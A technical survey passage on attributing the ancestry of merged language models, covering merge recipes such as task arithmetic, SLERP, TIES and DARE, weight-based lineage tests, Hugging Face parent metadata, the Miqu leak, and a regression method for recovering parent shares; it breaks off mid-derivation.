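# Attributing ancestry in merged and multi-parent language models

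## How language models are merged and how ancestry is tested

A merged language model combines the numerical weights of two or more existing models, usually without further training. Attributing its ancestry means determining from the finished model which models went into it and in what proportions, often without a trustworthy record of its origin.

Licensors want to know a model's ancestry because open licences often carry conditions, such as attribution or a ban on commercial use, which people can ignore by releasing a derivative under a new name. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) cites Llama3-V, a model derived from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 that its team released without attribution in 2024 and withdrew after public scrutiny. Owners of stolen or leaked weights also want to know. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model named Miqu to Hugging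 Face, the main site for sharing models, and the head of the French company Mistral later confirmed that it was an internal Mistral model leaked by an employee of a business partner. Inspectors of controlled models face a similar task when they must establish whether a system contains weights that its maker had no right to use. Both historical cases involved a single ancestor, whereas a merged model has several, each of which may account for only part of the result.

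### Weights, fine-tunes and task vectors

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. A "7B" model has about seven billion of them, arranged in matrices that form a stack of layers. A base model is the result of the first and most expensive training run, on a very large body of text. Anyone who has its weights can train it further on narrower material, such as mathematics problems, to produce a fine-tune.

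Subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tune's, number by number, leaves a list of the changes that the extra training made. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, named this list the task vector:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{fine-tune}} - \theta_{\text{base}}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all of a model's weights. The task vector captures what the model learned in fine-tuning, and one can add it to a model's weights or subtract it from them. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on toxic comments and then subtracted the task vector from the original model. Toxic text fell from 4.8% of the model's output to 0.8%, with little loss of fluency.

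Task vectors are small. *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) found that ordinary fine-tuning usually changes a weight by no more than 0.002, although continued pretraining (a longer second round of general training) can change it by around 0.03. Task vectors also tend to point in unrelated directions. Ilharco and colleagues measured the angles between them in an image model and found that most were close to right angles, except between similar tasks, such as two kinds of digit recognition.

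For example, suppose a base model has only three weights, (1.00, −0.50, 0.20). Parent A, a fine-tune of the base, has weights (1.10, −0.50, 0.20). Training changed only the first weight, so A's task vector is (0.10, 0, 0). Parent B has weights (1.00, −0.50, 0.40), so its task vector is (0, 0, 0.20).

### Recipes for merging

The simplest merge is a weighted average. Each parent's weights enter with a coefficient, called its share, and the shares add up to one:

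$$\theta_{\text{merge}} = \sum_i \alpha_i \theta_i, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

The toy merge of 60% A and 40% B has weights (1.06, −0.50, 0.28). The first weight is 0.6 × 1.10 + 0.4 × 1.00, and the third is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.40. People merge models to get some of the abilities of both parents while running only one model.

Averaging two models with nothing in common usually ruins both. A network can perform the same function with its internal units in any order, so the twelfth unit in one model may do the work of the nine-hundredth in another, and the average then mixes parts that do not correspond. Fine-tunes of one base model escape this because they inherit its ordering. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, also give a bound on the damage. Loss is the error that training tries to reduce. If it varies smoothly and both parents have finished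 training, the loss of a 50/50 average exceeds the mean of the parents' losses by at most

$$\frac{L}{8}\,\lVert \theta_1 - \theta_2 \rVert^2$$

where $L$ measures how sharply the loss can curve. Parents that have stayed close together therefore lose little. Methods for aligning independently trained models before averaging do exist, but Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues (2024), in *Arcee's MergeKit*, the paper on the standard merging toolkit, wrote that they did not yet share the adoption or success of merging from a common start. The usual case for an inspector is thus a same-family merge, whose parents all descend from one base model.

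Spherical linear interpolation, or SLERP, deals with a side effect of averaging. The straight-line average of two vectors that point in different directions is shorter than the parents' lengths would suggest, and the shrinkage can degrade the model. SLERP follows an arc between the parents instead:

$$\theta_{\text{merge}} = \frac{\theta_A \sin(\alpha_A\,\Omega) + \theta_B \sin(\alpha_B\,\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}$$

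Here $\alpha_A$ and $\alpha_B$ are the two shares, which add up to one, and $\Omega$ is the angle between the parents. SLERP takes two parents at a time, and practitioners usually apply it layer by layer. When the parents come from one family, SLERP differs little from plain averaging. The toy parents are about 10 degrees apart, and a 60/40 SLERP gives (1.064, −0.502, 0.281), almost the plain average. Real parents are often closer still. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, a tool for checking descent from weights, put their cosine at 0.99 or above. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at a right angle. At 0.99, a 50/50 SLERP gives each parent a coefficient of 0.501.

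Task arithmetic starts from the base model and adds scaled task vectors:

$$\theta_{\text{merge}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_i \lambda_i \tau_i$$

Adding task vectors lets each parent's changes go in at full strength, where an average would halve them. *Have You Merged My Model?* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2024) points out that if the coefficients add up to one, the result is the weighted average again. Otherwise, the base model also has a share, equal to one minus their sum. Adding both toy task vectors at full strength gives (1.10, −0.50, 0.40), which is 1 part A, 1 part B and −1 part base. These numbers are only loosely "proportions", since a share can be negative and two parents can each have a share of 1.

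TIES (short for trim, elect sign and merge) is an attempt to stop parents from cancelling each other out. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, observed that averaging shrinks an important change when another parent moved the same weight the other way, or barely moved it at all. Their procedure has three steps:

1. In each task vector, keep only the largest changes (typically the top 20%) and set the rest to zero.
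2. For each weight, add up the surviving changes and take the sign of the total.
3. Average only the changes that have that sign, ignoring the zeros, then scale the result and add it to the base model.

If one parent raises a weight by 0.10 and another lowers it by 0.04, plain averaging changes the weight by 0.03. TIES changes it by 0.10, and the second parent leaves no direct trace at that position.

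DARE (drop and rescale), introduced by Yu and colleagues, can be applied before any merging recipe that uses task vectors. It sets each entry of a task vector to zero with probability $p$ and multiplies the rest by $1/(1-p)$, which keeps the expected change the same. It also aims to reduce collisions between parents. Yu and colleagues could drop 90% of the changes, and in some models 99%, with little harm, but the method broke down on models whose weights had moved far through continued pretraining. DARE adds noise to the weights that an inspector examines. With $p = 0.5$, the first weight of the 60/40 toy merge is 1.12 or 1.00 with equal probability, and never the average of 1.06.

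Newer merging methods have not proved better than older ones. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) used six methods to merge mixed sets of public fine-tunes of four base models, and tested the results on sixteen benchmarks. Only task arithmetic, one of the older methods, reliably produced gains, and those were generally under one percentage point. An inspector therefore has no reason to assume that a merge of unknown origin used the latest method.

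In layer splicing, the builder stacks whole layers from one or more models into a new model, often of unusual depth, without averaging their weights. Goddard and colleagues name Goliath-120b as a popular example. A common variant, depth up-scaling, uses two copies of a single model with $n$ layers. The builder removes the last $m$ layers from one copy and the first $m$ from the other, then stacks what remains to get $2(n-m)$ layers. *XMainframe* (2024) describes taking a 30-layer coding model to 48 layers this way, with $m = 6$. The stacked model at first performs worse than the original, so the builder trains it further. The best-known case, *SOLAR 10.7B* (2023), averaged 66.0 across six benchmarks, against 61.0 for Mistral 7B. Because each layer of a splice comes entirely from one parent, a map showing where each layer came from would be much more informative than a single overall share.

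The last recipe keeps the parents apart. In a mixture of experts, several sub-networks sit side by side and a small router decides how much each one contributes to a given input $x$:

$$y = \sum_i g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

$E_i$ is the output of expert $i$ and $g_i$ is the router's weight for it. Installing fine-tunes as the experts can combine them without interference. MergeKit has a script for this, which initializes the router either from example prompts or at random. The merged model takes more memory because its file must hold every expert. Each expert again has no fixed share to find, since the router's weights change with the input.

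### Three questions about one ancestor

Given a merge and a suspected ancestor X, an inspector may ask whether the merge is related to X, whether X is a direct parent, and what X's share was. A high similarity score is not enough to answer all three questions, though people often confuse them and treat it as if it were. The toy merge shows why when the table compares it with five models. C is another fine-tune of the same base model but was not used in the merge. U comes from a different base model.

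| Model | Weights | Role in the merge | Cosine with the merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (1.00, −0.50, 0.20) | Ancestor through A and B | 0.9981 |
| A | (1.10, −0.50, 0.20) | Parent, share 0.6 | 0.9974 |
| B | (1.00, −0.50, 0.40) | Parent, share 0.4 | 0.9938 |
| C | (1.00, −0.45, 0.20) | None | 0.9984 |
| U | (0.30, 0.90, −0.40) | None | −0.1967 |

Relatedness is easy to establish, because every member of the family scores above 0.99 and the outsider scores far lower. But C, which contributed nothing, and the base model both score higher than the two true parents. The weights that all four models inherited dominate the comparison, so the small changes that would distinguish a parent from a sibling barely affect the score.

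Real models show the same gap between related and unrelated models. Bin Adil and Aamir report a cosine similarity of 0.998 between Mistral 7B and a compressed copy of it, against 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape. Merged models also resemble their parents. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compared EvoLLM-JP-7B, a merge of three models, with each of the three, and most of its tests showed substantial similarity in every comparison. This is good evidence that the merge is related to all three, but the similarity scores can't be converted into each parent's share.

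A merged model's distance from a parent cannot be converted into that parent's share of the merge, at least when the recipe is unknown. *Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) measures the distance between models on a scale from 0 to about 1.57, with independent models near the top. Equal mixtures of Qwen3-1.7B's base and instruction-tuned versions were 0.143 to 0.146 from each parent, halfway between the two. Merges made with DARE at $p = 0.9$ were 0.77 to 0.81 from each parent. A large distance may therefore result from a small share or from the merging method.

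Most scores are symmetric (the similarity of X to Y equals that of Y to X), so they cannot be used to distinguish a parent from its child. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) address this in *Witness Overlap* by using a third model from the same family, the witness. The directions from a parent to two of its fine-tunes have little in common, but the directions from one fine-tune to the parent and to the other fine-tune overlap because both lead back towards the parent. In the toy family, the cosine between the directions from the base model to A and B is 0, while the cosine between the directions from A to the base model and B is 0.45. The model with the lower cosine is more likely to be the parent.

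On real language models, the method picked the right parent in 95.3% of decisions when Li and colleagues specified that the pair was parent and child. Deciding whether a pair was parent and child or siblings was harder, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on the two kinds of pair) of 82.4%. Most of the models were ordinary fine-tunes with one declared base model each. A merge has several parents, so a test of its ancestry needs to return a set of models. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) defines the task as examining many candidates and returning the true parents if they are among them, or an empty set otherwise.

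A parent's share is hard to recover because it is a coefficient in the merge recipe and does not measure how much that parent changed the result. In the toy merge, A had the larger share, but B's fine-tuning had moved it twice as far from the base model. The merged model therefore sits 0.06 from the base along A's direction and 0.08 along B's. An inspector who judged shares by the size of these changes would rank the parents in the wrong order. Subtracting the base model and then fitting the coefficients can correct for this, and the argument that shares can be recovered depends on that step.

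### What lineage tests inspect

A lineage test is a procedure for deciding whether one model descends from another. Lineage tests differ in the access they need, and weight tests need both models' weights, which they compare directly. The simplest compute a cosine, as in the table, but this fails if someone hides a model's origin by reordering its units or rotating its internal coordinates, neither of which changes its behaviour. Ritch's method therefore converts each layer into quantities that these changes don't affect. It expresses those quantities in terms of the words and word-pieces that both models have in their vocabularies, so it can also compare models of different sizes.

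Training can also make unrelated networks look related, because it gives many networks a similar internal structure. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, remove this common component and compare what is left. On small test networks and GPT-2, their score completely separated true descendants from independent models and from distilled ones. Distillation means training a new model to imitate another's outputs, which passes on behaviour but no weights. Weight tests therefore cannot detect it, which is an advantage for an inspector specifically looking for copied weights.

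In an activation test, the inspector runs both models on the same prompts and compares the internal values they produce. The inspector still needs the weights and must choose the prompts carefully.

Output tests need only what a model returns to a user, sometimes including the probabilities it assigns to each next word. *SetPrint* (2026), for instance, sends each model four questions and four misspelled versions of each, collects ten answers to every one (200 in all), and compares how the misspellings change each model's answers. Output tests are weak evidence of ancestry when models behave alike without common descent. Ritch found that PhyloLM, another output test, placed unrelated models from the same laboratory closer together than unrelated models from different laboratories. The weight-based distance treated both kinds of pair as independent.

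A signal may also be intrinsic or injected. An intrinsic fingerprint is a pattern left by ordinary training, and every test described so far relies on one. An injected fingerprint, which Xu and colleagues call "invasive", is one the owner trains into the model before release. Cong and colleagues describe a scheme called Instructional Fingerprint, in which the owner fine-tunes the model on a few secret inputs until it answers each with a set phrase. Later the owner sends those inputs to a suspect model and looks for the phrase. A match is hard to explain as coincidence, but the test works only if the owner planted the fingerprint in advance and the inspector knows the secret inputs.

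Text watermarking is a related technique that gives generated text a statistical pattern that someone with the key can detect. Software outside the weights often creates this pattern by influencing the choice of each word. Cong and colleagues note that anyone who downloads the weights controls that software and can leave the watermark out.

### Scores and false accusations

Most tests end in a number, and someone has to decide how high is high enough. Four terms recur.

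- The p-value is the probability of a score at least this high if the two models were unrelated.
- The false positive rate is the proportion of unrelated pairs that a test labels as related.
- The true positive rate is the proportion of related pairs that it labels as related.
- AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random related pair outscores a random unrelated one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

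A raw similarity score means little without scores from unrelated models for comparison. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, on a statistic from their attention layers. Huawei denied any derivation. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued about the figure for days until someone compared it with the scores for unrelated pairs, which range from roughly 0.3 to 0.7.

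AUROC can also make a test look better than it is. On one benchmark of 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs, Ritch lists two older weight tests, HuRef and Trace, with nearly identical AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.959. At a false positive rate of 1%, however, HuRef detects 87% of the related pairs and Trace only 67%. The detection rate at few false positives matters more to anyone who might make a public accusation, because even a 1% false positive rate across a thousand unrelated models means about ten wrongly accused developers. For this reason, *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) also reports the area under only the part of the curve where the false positive rate is below 5%. Even the 1% figure is unreliable on a small benchmark, since one false positive among 90 unrelated pairs is a rate of 1.1%.

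Benchmark results also depend on which unrelated pairs are chosen. Bin Adil and Aamir report an AUROC of 1.0 for their tool on 13 related and 107 unrelated pairs, which they read as "no errors at this scale". The tool also picked the right base model out of eight candidates in all 13 cases. They left same-family wrong parents out of the unrelated pool, which is reasonable because those models do share ancestry. The benchmark therefore measures how well the tool finds the family and the base model. The basic scan did less well on same-family merges, whose parents are fine-tunes within one family. It placed AlphaMonarch-7B, the product of a chain of merges among Mistral fine-tunes, in the correct family but did not flag it as a merge.

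## How merging is practised and why parentage goes unrecorded

Making a merge like Monarch-7B, the parent of AlphaMonarch-7B, takes no training and very little equipment. The usual tool is MergeKit, which people had already used for thousands of merges when Goddard and colleagues described it in 2024. The builder writes a short configuration file in YAML, a plain text format of names and values. The file for Monarch-7B looks roughly like this, with the models' names left out:

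```yaml
merge_method: dare_ties
base_model: shared-base
models:
  - model: parent-1
    parameters: {weight: 0.36, density: 0.6}
  - model: parent-2
    parameters: {weight: 0.34, density: 0.6}
  - model: parent-3
    parameters: {weight: 0.30, density: 0.6}
```

The method combines DARE's random dropping with the sign vote from TIES. The weights are the parents' shares in the merge, and a density of 0.6 keeps about 60% of each task vector's entries.

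A parent's share can also vary from layer to layer. Bin Adil and Aamir reproduce the published recipe for NeuralPipe-7B-slerp, a SLERP merge of two Mistral fine-tunes. For the attention matrices, the recipe gives five values (0, 0.5, 0.3, 0.7 and 1), which MergeKit interpolates across the model's 32 layers. For the MLP matrices, the values are 1, 0.5, 0.7, 0.3 and 0. In the last layers, the attention matrices therefore come mostly from one parent and the MLP matrices mostly from the other, which a single overall share would hide.

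MergeKit loads only the matrices it needs for the current step, so it runs even on a laptop without a graphics processor. It also has a web version that takes the user's configuration file and a destination, then uploads the finished model directly to Hugging Face. The cloud company Spheron reported in April 2026 that a TIES merge of 70B models took 45 minutes on one rented processor and cost about $1.51. A 7B merge has a tenth of the weights, so at that rate it would take under five minutes.

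In evolutionary merging, software chooses the recipe by trying many settings, testing the merged models and repeatedly varying the better ones. It can search over each parent's share, or leave the parents' weights unchanged and search for the best route through their layers. A search of this kind produced EvoLLM-JP. Spheron put the cost of a 100-merge search at about $24, for three hours on four processors.

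The results can be good enough to justify the small effort. Goddard and colleagues merged Meditron-7B, a medical fine-tune of Llama 2, with Llama 2's chat version. The SLERP merge scored 48.0 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 33.1 for the medical parent and 46.4 for the chat parent. It also beat both parents on all three medical tests.

### Leaderboards and merges of merges

Much of the early merging was competitive. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, since discontinued, publicly ranked open models by their scores on a fixed set of benchmarks. Because merging takes so little compute, a builder could make many merges and see which scored well. *TheTop 7B DPO S2 v0.2*, for instance, is a SLERP merge of "top 7B models" and belongs to a collection of 1,292 experimental merges.

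Many top models are already merges, so merging them soon produces long pedigrees. One chain starts with una-cybertron-7b-v2, a fine-tune by the user fblgit. Another user, Q-bert, merged a version of it into MetaMath-Cybertron-Starling. The group AIDC-ai-business trained that merge further on examples of preferred answers and released it as Marcoroni-7B-v3. mlabonne then merged Marcoroni with another merge, Mistral-7B-Merge-14-v0.1, to create *Marcoro14-7B-slerp*. A copy of its model card, *mlabonne Marcoro14 7B slerp gguf*, describes it as the best 7B model on the leaderboard.

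The tags on Marcoro14 list its two immediate parents and nothing earlier. To find una-cybertron, an earlier ancestor, a reader has to go from page to page, and one of the pages is missing. Leaderboard users suspected that Marcoroni's training data had included questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics. Marcoroni later disappeared from Hugging Face, but its descendants remained available. Anyone who wants to compare Marcoro14 with Marcoroni needs to find a saved copy of Marcoroni.

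The chain from Monarch-7B to AlphaMonarch-7B is shorter and better recorded. Monarch's three parents were fine-tunes from a family called Beagle, and its author published the share each contributed. AlphaMonarch descends from Monarch alone, so the three Beagle models are its ancestors but not its parents. Because Monarch's recipe is public, Bin Adil and Aamir could use it to test whether they could recover the shares from the model's weights.

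Repeated merging also shrinks each ancestor's contribution. If every generation is an equal merge of two models, an ancestor's share halves each time and is about 3% after five generations, unless it re-enters through another parent. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped the declared relations among 1.86 million models and found lines of descent nearly 40 generations long, through all kinds of derivation, not only merging. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, measured a model's influence by the downloads of its descendants and found that merged language models scored 30% higher on average than their unmerged siblings. They note that merging may not be the cause, and people who merge do tend to start from popular models.

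The leaderboard gave builders a reason to leave merges untagged. Its staff relied on uploaders to tag merges, and they confirmed in *Disconcerting Perception Surrounding Invisible "Merge" Due to Open LLM Leaderboard Defaults* that merges were hidden by default, so tagging a merge made it less visible. In *merged models marked as non merged in the leaderboard*, fblgit complained that some merges were passing as trained models, and the staff offered to flag any that users reported. Missing tags were not always deliberate, though. When ThiloteE accused a builder of "obfuscating" the rankings in *Add merge tag*, the reply was that the tags had been there and had somehow vanished.

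### What Hugging Face records about parents

Ritch counted 3,265,679 models on Hugging Face on 23 November 2026, of which 441,895 had the text-generation tag. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face Models*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) found 100,576 models created in 2022 and 1,145,805 created in 2025. Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) report over 40,000 public merges in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*. That is a little over 1% of all models on the site, or around 9% of those tagged text-generation if nearly all merges have that tag. Any such count is likely to miss merges that nobody labelled.

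The site's main record of ancestry is the base_model field, in the metadata at the top of the model card (the README file that describes the model publicly). Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains that the uploader can enter one model's identifier or several, and that a merge should list two or more. Unless the uploader states the relation, the site infers whether the new model is a fine-tune, a merge, an adapter (a small add-on to a model) or a quantized copy (one stored at lower numerical precision). The field holds only names, so each parent's share, the merging method and the layer ranges appear only if the builder adds them elsewhere, for example by publishing the MergeKit file.

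Uploaders don't have to fill in the base_model field. Hugging Face's *Building a model card* says that a card is not required, and Bin Adil and Aamir note that nobody checks what uploaders enter. People sometimes add missing entries later by hand. In *Add base_model metadata*, a Hugging Face employee, davanstrien, proposed the missing entry for one model, and its owner accepted it. In *Add base model metadata to model card*, thesunday proposed a similar change in order to "trace the genealogy of merged models", and Q-bert accepted it. With over three million models, manual repair will fill only a small share of the gaps.

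Bin Adil and Aamir cite Horwitz and colleagues for the claim that over 60% of models document no parent. In the published atlas paper, however, that figure refers to models with no model card, and another passage gives it as over 50%. Even the lower figure looks too high, because Laufer and colleagues downloaded every card they could find and got 1,247,149, which covered 67% of models.

Horwitz and colleagues reported in 2025 that fewer than 30% of models on the site have a recorded parent. Some of the others have no parent to record, because the site holds many small models trained from scratch as well as large language models.

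A card may still identify the parent when the field is empty. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested this on 2,055 derived models with known bases, after stripping out the metadata. The model names in the card's text included the right base in 54.3% of cases. But 94% of these cases were fine-tunes, which usually have one parent to mention, so the result is weak evidence about merges.

Model documentation also gets shorter with each generation. Laufer and colleagues found that a derived model's card is on average about half as long as its parent's, and that about 30% of derived models have cards with wording that marks them as automatically generated. The licence changed in 15% of 320,065 parent-child links, most often to one with fewer restrictions. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone passing on a derivative to include the agreement, but models that moved away from it most often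 switched to the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, which don't require this. An inspector who relies on the latest card may therefore miss a condition attached several generations earlier.

Based on interviews and surveys of people who build on these models, *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) identifies the two worst barriers to tracing lineage as undocumented base models and records scattered across Hugging Face, GitHub and academic papers.

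### An audit of parent labels

The parent labels that do exist can be wrong. In November 2026, Ritch used Spanner, the weight-based distance described earlier, to check 101 parent labels on Hugging Face. Two models were each 1.5706 from their listed parents, about the distance between unrelated models. One was listed as a derivative of Google's Gemma 2 2B, and the other, a 0.5B model, was listed as a child of Llama 3.2 1B.

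Ritch also found models that were related to the listed parent but closer to another model:

| Model | Listed parent | Distance to it | Closest match | Distance to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRPO (eight training runs) | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.287 | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.003–0.004 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Thinking-Distil | Disctil-Qwen3-1.7B | 0.062 | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.004 |
| Dualmind-Qwen-1.7B-Thinking | DualMinded-Qwen3-1.7B | 0.063 | Qwen3-1.7B-Thinking-Distil | 0.005 |
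| Qwen3-1.7B-Base-pruned-medium | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 1.056 | Qwen3-1.7B | 1.034 |

The FRPO runs look like a simple mix-up, since an uploader could easily confuse Qwen3-1.7B, the instruction-tuned model, with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the pretrained one. In the last row, both distances are large because someone had pruned the model (removed some of its weights), but the remaining weights differ from Qwen3-1.7B's by only about 0.1%, compared with about 10% from the listed parent's. The model is an exact copy of another upload, a pruned Qwen3-1.7B.

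Ritch does not call any of these labels false, and that seems right. Pruning can push the distance close to its maximum even when the weights are inherited. Spanner missed the known link between Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. Meta had pruned the larger model and then trained the smaller one to imitate it. The 0.5B model in the audit may have a similar history, since it is half the size of its listed parent. A closer match to an unlisted model is better evidence of a labelling error, but the distance is symmetric, so the closest match could be a child or a sibling of the audited model. None of this shows that an uploader meant to deceive.

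The audit also can't give an error rate for the whole site, because Ritch did not choose the 101 labels at random. A larger gap for merges is that the audit can pass a label that lists one parent and omits another, since the merge may still be close to the listed parent. Cost is not the main obstacle to wider checks, since Ritch estimates that comparing 1,000 8B-parameter models with one another would take about 17 hours and cost $30, not counting download time.

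### The Miqu merges

The leaked Mistral model Miqu shows how restricted weights can spread even when builders are open about using them. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, wrote on 31 January 2024 that the leaked files were a quantized and watermarked version of an old model, which Mistral had trained starting from Llama 2. That origin made Miqu easy to merge, because it shared the same ordering of internal units as the many fine-tunes of Llama 2's 70B model that hobbyists already had.

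The leak contained only compressed files, so the user 152334H converted them back to a format suitable for further work. The user sophosympatheia then made Midnight-Miqu-70B-v1.0, a SLERP merge of the converted weights with Midnight-Rose-70B, itself a merge of Llama 2 models. Version 1.5 is a merge of version 1.0 with another fine-tune, Tess-70B. Another user, wolfram, interleaved Miqu's layers with those of a Llama 2 model to make miquliz-120b.

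On Midnight-Miqu's card, its creator names the leaked model, warns that the merge is suitable only for personal use and leaves the legal risk to whoever downloads it. Mistral did not force the removal of the upload, and Mensch responded on its page by suggesting that the uploader consider attribution. The parentage was on record for the first generation, but someone who merges Midnight-Miqu with another model can correctly fill in the parent field with Midnight-Miqu and never mention Mistral.

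### Merging inside laboratories

Developers also routinely merge their own checkpoints (saved versions of a model in training). The Allen Institute for AI's 2025 report on OLMo 2 describes running the last stage of pretraining several times with the data in different orders and averaging the resulting models. According to Cohere's 2025 report on Command A, separate teams trained expert models for areas such as code and mathematics, and Cohere merged them into one model. Cohere then trained a second set of experts from that model by reinforcement learning, merged those, and finished with another round of training. Scharff and colleagues give the Bulgarian model BgGPT as an example of repeated merging, in which the developers merged expert models with the base model and then merged the results again.

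In these cases, one organisation made all the checkpoints and usually describes the process, so nothing is concealed. Evidence that a model is a merge is therefore not evidence of copying. An inspector may also find signs of merging but no matching parents, because the laboratory never released the intermediate checkpoints. A licensor needs to know whether some of the weights came from outside the organisation, and the inspector needs the outside model for comparison to establish that.

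## The view that merged weights reveal their parents and their shares

Common merging methods make it easier for an inspector to work out the parents' shares, if the inspector has the outside models for comparison. Most of these methods produce a weighted sum of the parents, or something close to one, so the inspector can find the shares by solving billions of linear equations with only a handful of unknowns. Bin Adil and Aamir make this case most directly, arguing that a merge's weights are enough to identify its family and, given the right candidates, to recover each parent's share.

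### Placing a merge in its family

Relatedness is easier to establish than shares, because further training changes a base model's weights so little. In *Human-Readable Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) treated all of a model's weights as one long vector and found that, once pretraining had converged, its direction barely changed during continued pretraining, fine-tuning on examples or training on human preferences. In *HuRef*, a later version of the same work, Zeng, Wang and colleagues report high cosine similarities between LLaMA-7B and descendants such as Alpaca and Vicuna, and similarities of almost zero between independently trained models. When they trained a model with an extra penalty for keeping its original direction, its performance quickly deteriorated.

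A merge is also close to the base model, and averaging can bring it closer than its parents are. If two parents have moved equally far from the base in unrelated directions, their 50/50 average is 71% as far from the base as either of them. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Transformer*, measured a cosine of 0.9993 between Llama 2 7B and a SLERP merge from its family, and 0.9997 between Mistral 7B and a merge called Triunvirato-7b. Unrelated models scored 0.0000. On Ritch's distance scale, where unrelated models are about 1.57 apart, a TIES merge of Qwen3-1.7B and three fine-tunes was between 0.183 and 0.225 from each parent.

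Li and colleagues checked whether merging also makes it harder to tell which of two models came first. They merged pairs of fine-tunes with TIES and with SLERP, then used their witness method to decide whether the base model or the merge came first. With a single witness, the method was right in 95.7% to 97.0% of cases, about as often as for ordinary fine-tunes. It did not identify which fine-tunes had gone into the merge.

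Plain cosine has weaknesses unrelated to merging. Wang and colleagues found a cosine of only 0.505 between Llama 2 7B and Llemma, a mathematics model with heavy further pretraining. A copy of Llama 2 with its internal units reordered scored 0.386. They therefore used the singular values of products of attention matrices, which measure how strongly each product stretches its inputs and do not change when units are reordered. On one version of this test, the reordered copy scored 1.0000 and the two merges scored 0.9998 and 0.9997.

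The centered residual signature of Thakur and Khoury solves the reordering problem in a different way. Each layer of a language model has a block that reads from the model's main stream of information through one matrix, $W_{\text{in}}$, and writes back to it through another, $W_{\text{out}}$. The method has four steps:

1. Multiply the two matrices to get $M = W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}}$. Reordering the units between them cancels out in the product.
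2. Subtract the part of $M$ that lies along the identity matrix, which is the structure that unrelated networks share.
3. Scale what remains to unit length. This is the block's signature.
4. Match each block in one model to the most similar block in the other, and average the cosines of the matched signatures.

With $d$ as the width of the matrix and $\operatorname{tr}(M)$ as the sum of its diagonal entries, step 2 is

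$$R = M - \frac{\operatorname{tr}(M)}{d}\,I$$

In small GPT-2 models, this subtraction reduced the average similarity between independent models from 0.027 to 0.0015. When Thakur and Khoury compared public models with Llama 2 7B, its chat version scored 0.995, Vicuna 0.996 and the heavily retrained Code Llama 0.336. None of seven independent models with the same architecture scored above 0.0004.

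The evidence on merges is more limited than the paper's abstract may suggest. The "LoRA-merged" models in the abstract are single fine-tunes, made by folding a small adapter into the base model. Thakur and Khoury tested real merges only in toy networks with 16 blocks, mixing a reference network with an independently trained one. The score rose with the reference network's share (a rank correlation of 0.96), but ordinary cosine similarity did equally well. In a merge of models from the same family, every candidate parent would score highly.

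The signature is also a poor starting point for calculating shares, because multiplying two mixed matrices does not give a simple mixture of the products. If A's share is $\alpha$ and B's is $1-\alpha$, the merge's product is

$$M = \alpha^2 M_A + (1-\alpha)^2 M_B + \alpha(1-\alpha)\left(W^A_{\text{out}}W^B_{\text{in}} + W^B_{\text{out}}W^A_{\text{in}}\right)$$

The last term belongs to neither parent. To find the shares, it is simpler to go back to the weights themselves.

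### Solving for the shares

Let $y$ be the merge's weights and $x_1, x_2, \dots$ the weights of the candidate parents. The inspector wants shares $\alpha_i$ that satisfy

$$y \approx \sum_i \alpha_i x_i$$

Least-squares regression finds the shares that make the squared errors, added up over all the weights, as small as possible.

Regressing the merged model's raw weights directly on its parents' weights is fragile. Parents from one family typically have cosines of 0.99 or more with one another, so raising one share and lowering another barely changes the sum. In the toy example, the true merge was 60% A and 40% B, but a mixture with the shares swapped has a cosine of 0.9993 with it. Because wrong shares fit almost as well as the right ones, a small disturbance can change the estimate. Bin Adil and Aamir say that in practice this regression outputs noise.

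Their solution is to require the shares to sum to one. If $x_0$ is the base model, its share must be one minus the sum of the others:

$$y \approx \Big(1 - \sum_{i \geq 1} \alpha_i\Big)x_0 + \sum_{i \geq 1} \alpha_i x_i$$

Moving $x_0$ to the left-hand side gives

$$y - x_0 \approx \sum_{i \geq 1} \alpha_i (x_i - x_0)$$

The left-hand side is now the merge's total change from the base model, and each $x_i - x_0$ is a parent's task vector. The shared base weights have cancelled out, leaving only the changes that distinguish the parents.

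In the toy example, the base model is (1.00, −0.50, 0.20) and the merge is (1.06, −0.50, 0.28), so the total change is (0.06, 0, 0.08). The task vectors are (0.10, 0, 0) for A and (0, 0, 0.20) for B:

$$(0.06,\ 0,\ 0.08) = \alpha_A(0.10,\ 0,\ 0) + \alpha_B(0,\ 0,\ 0.20)$$

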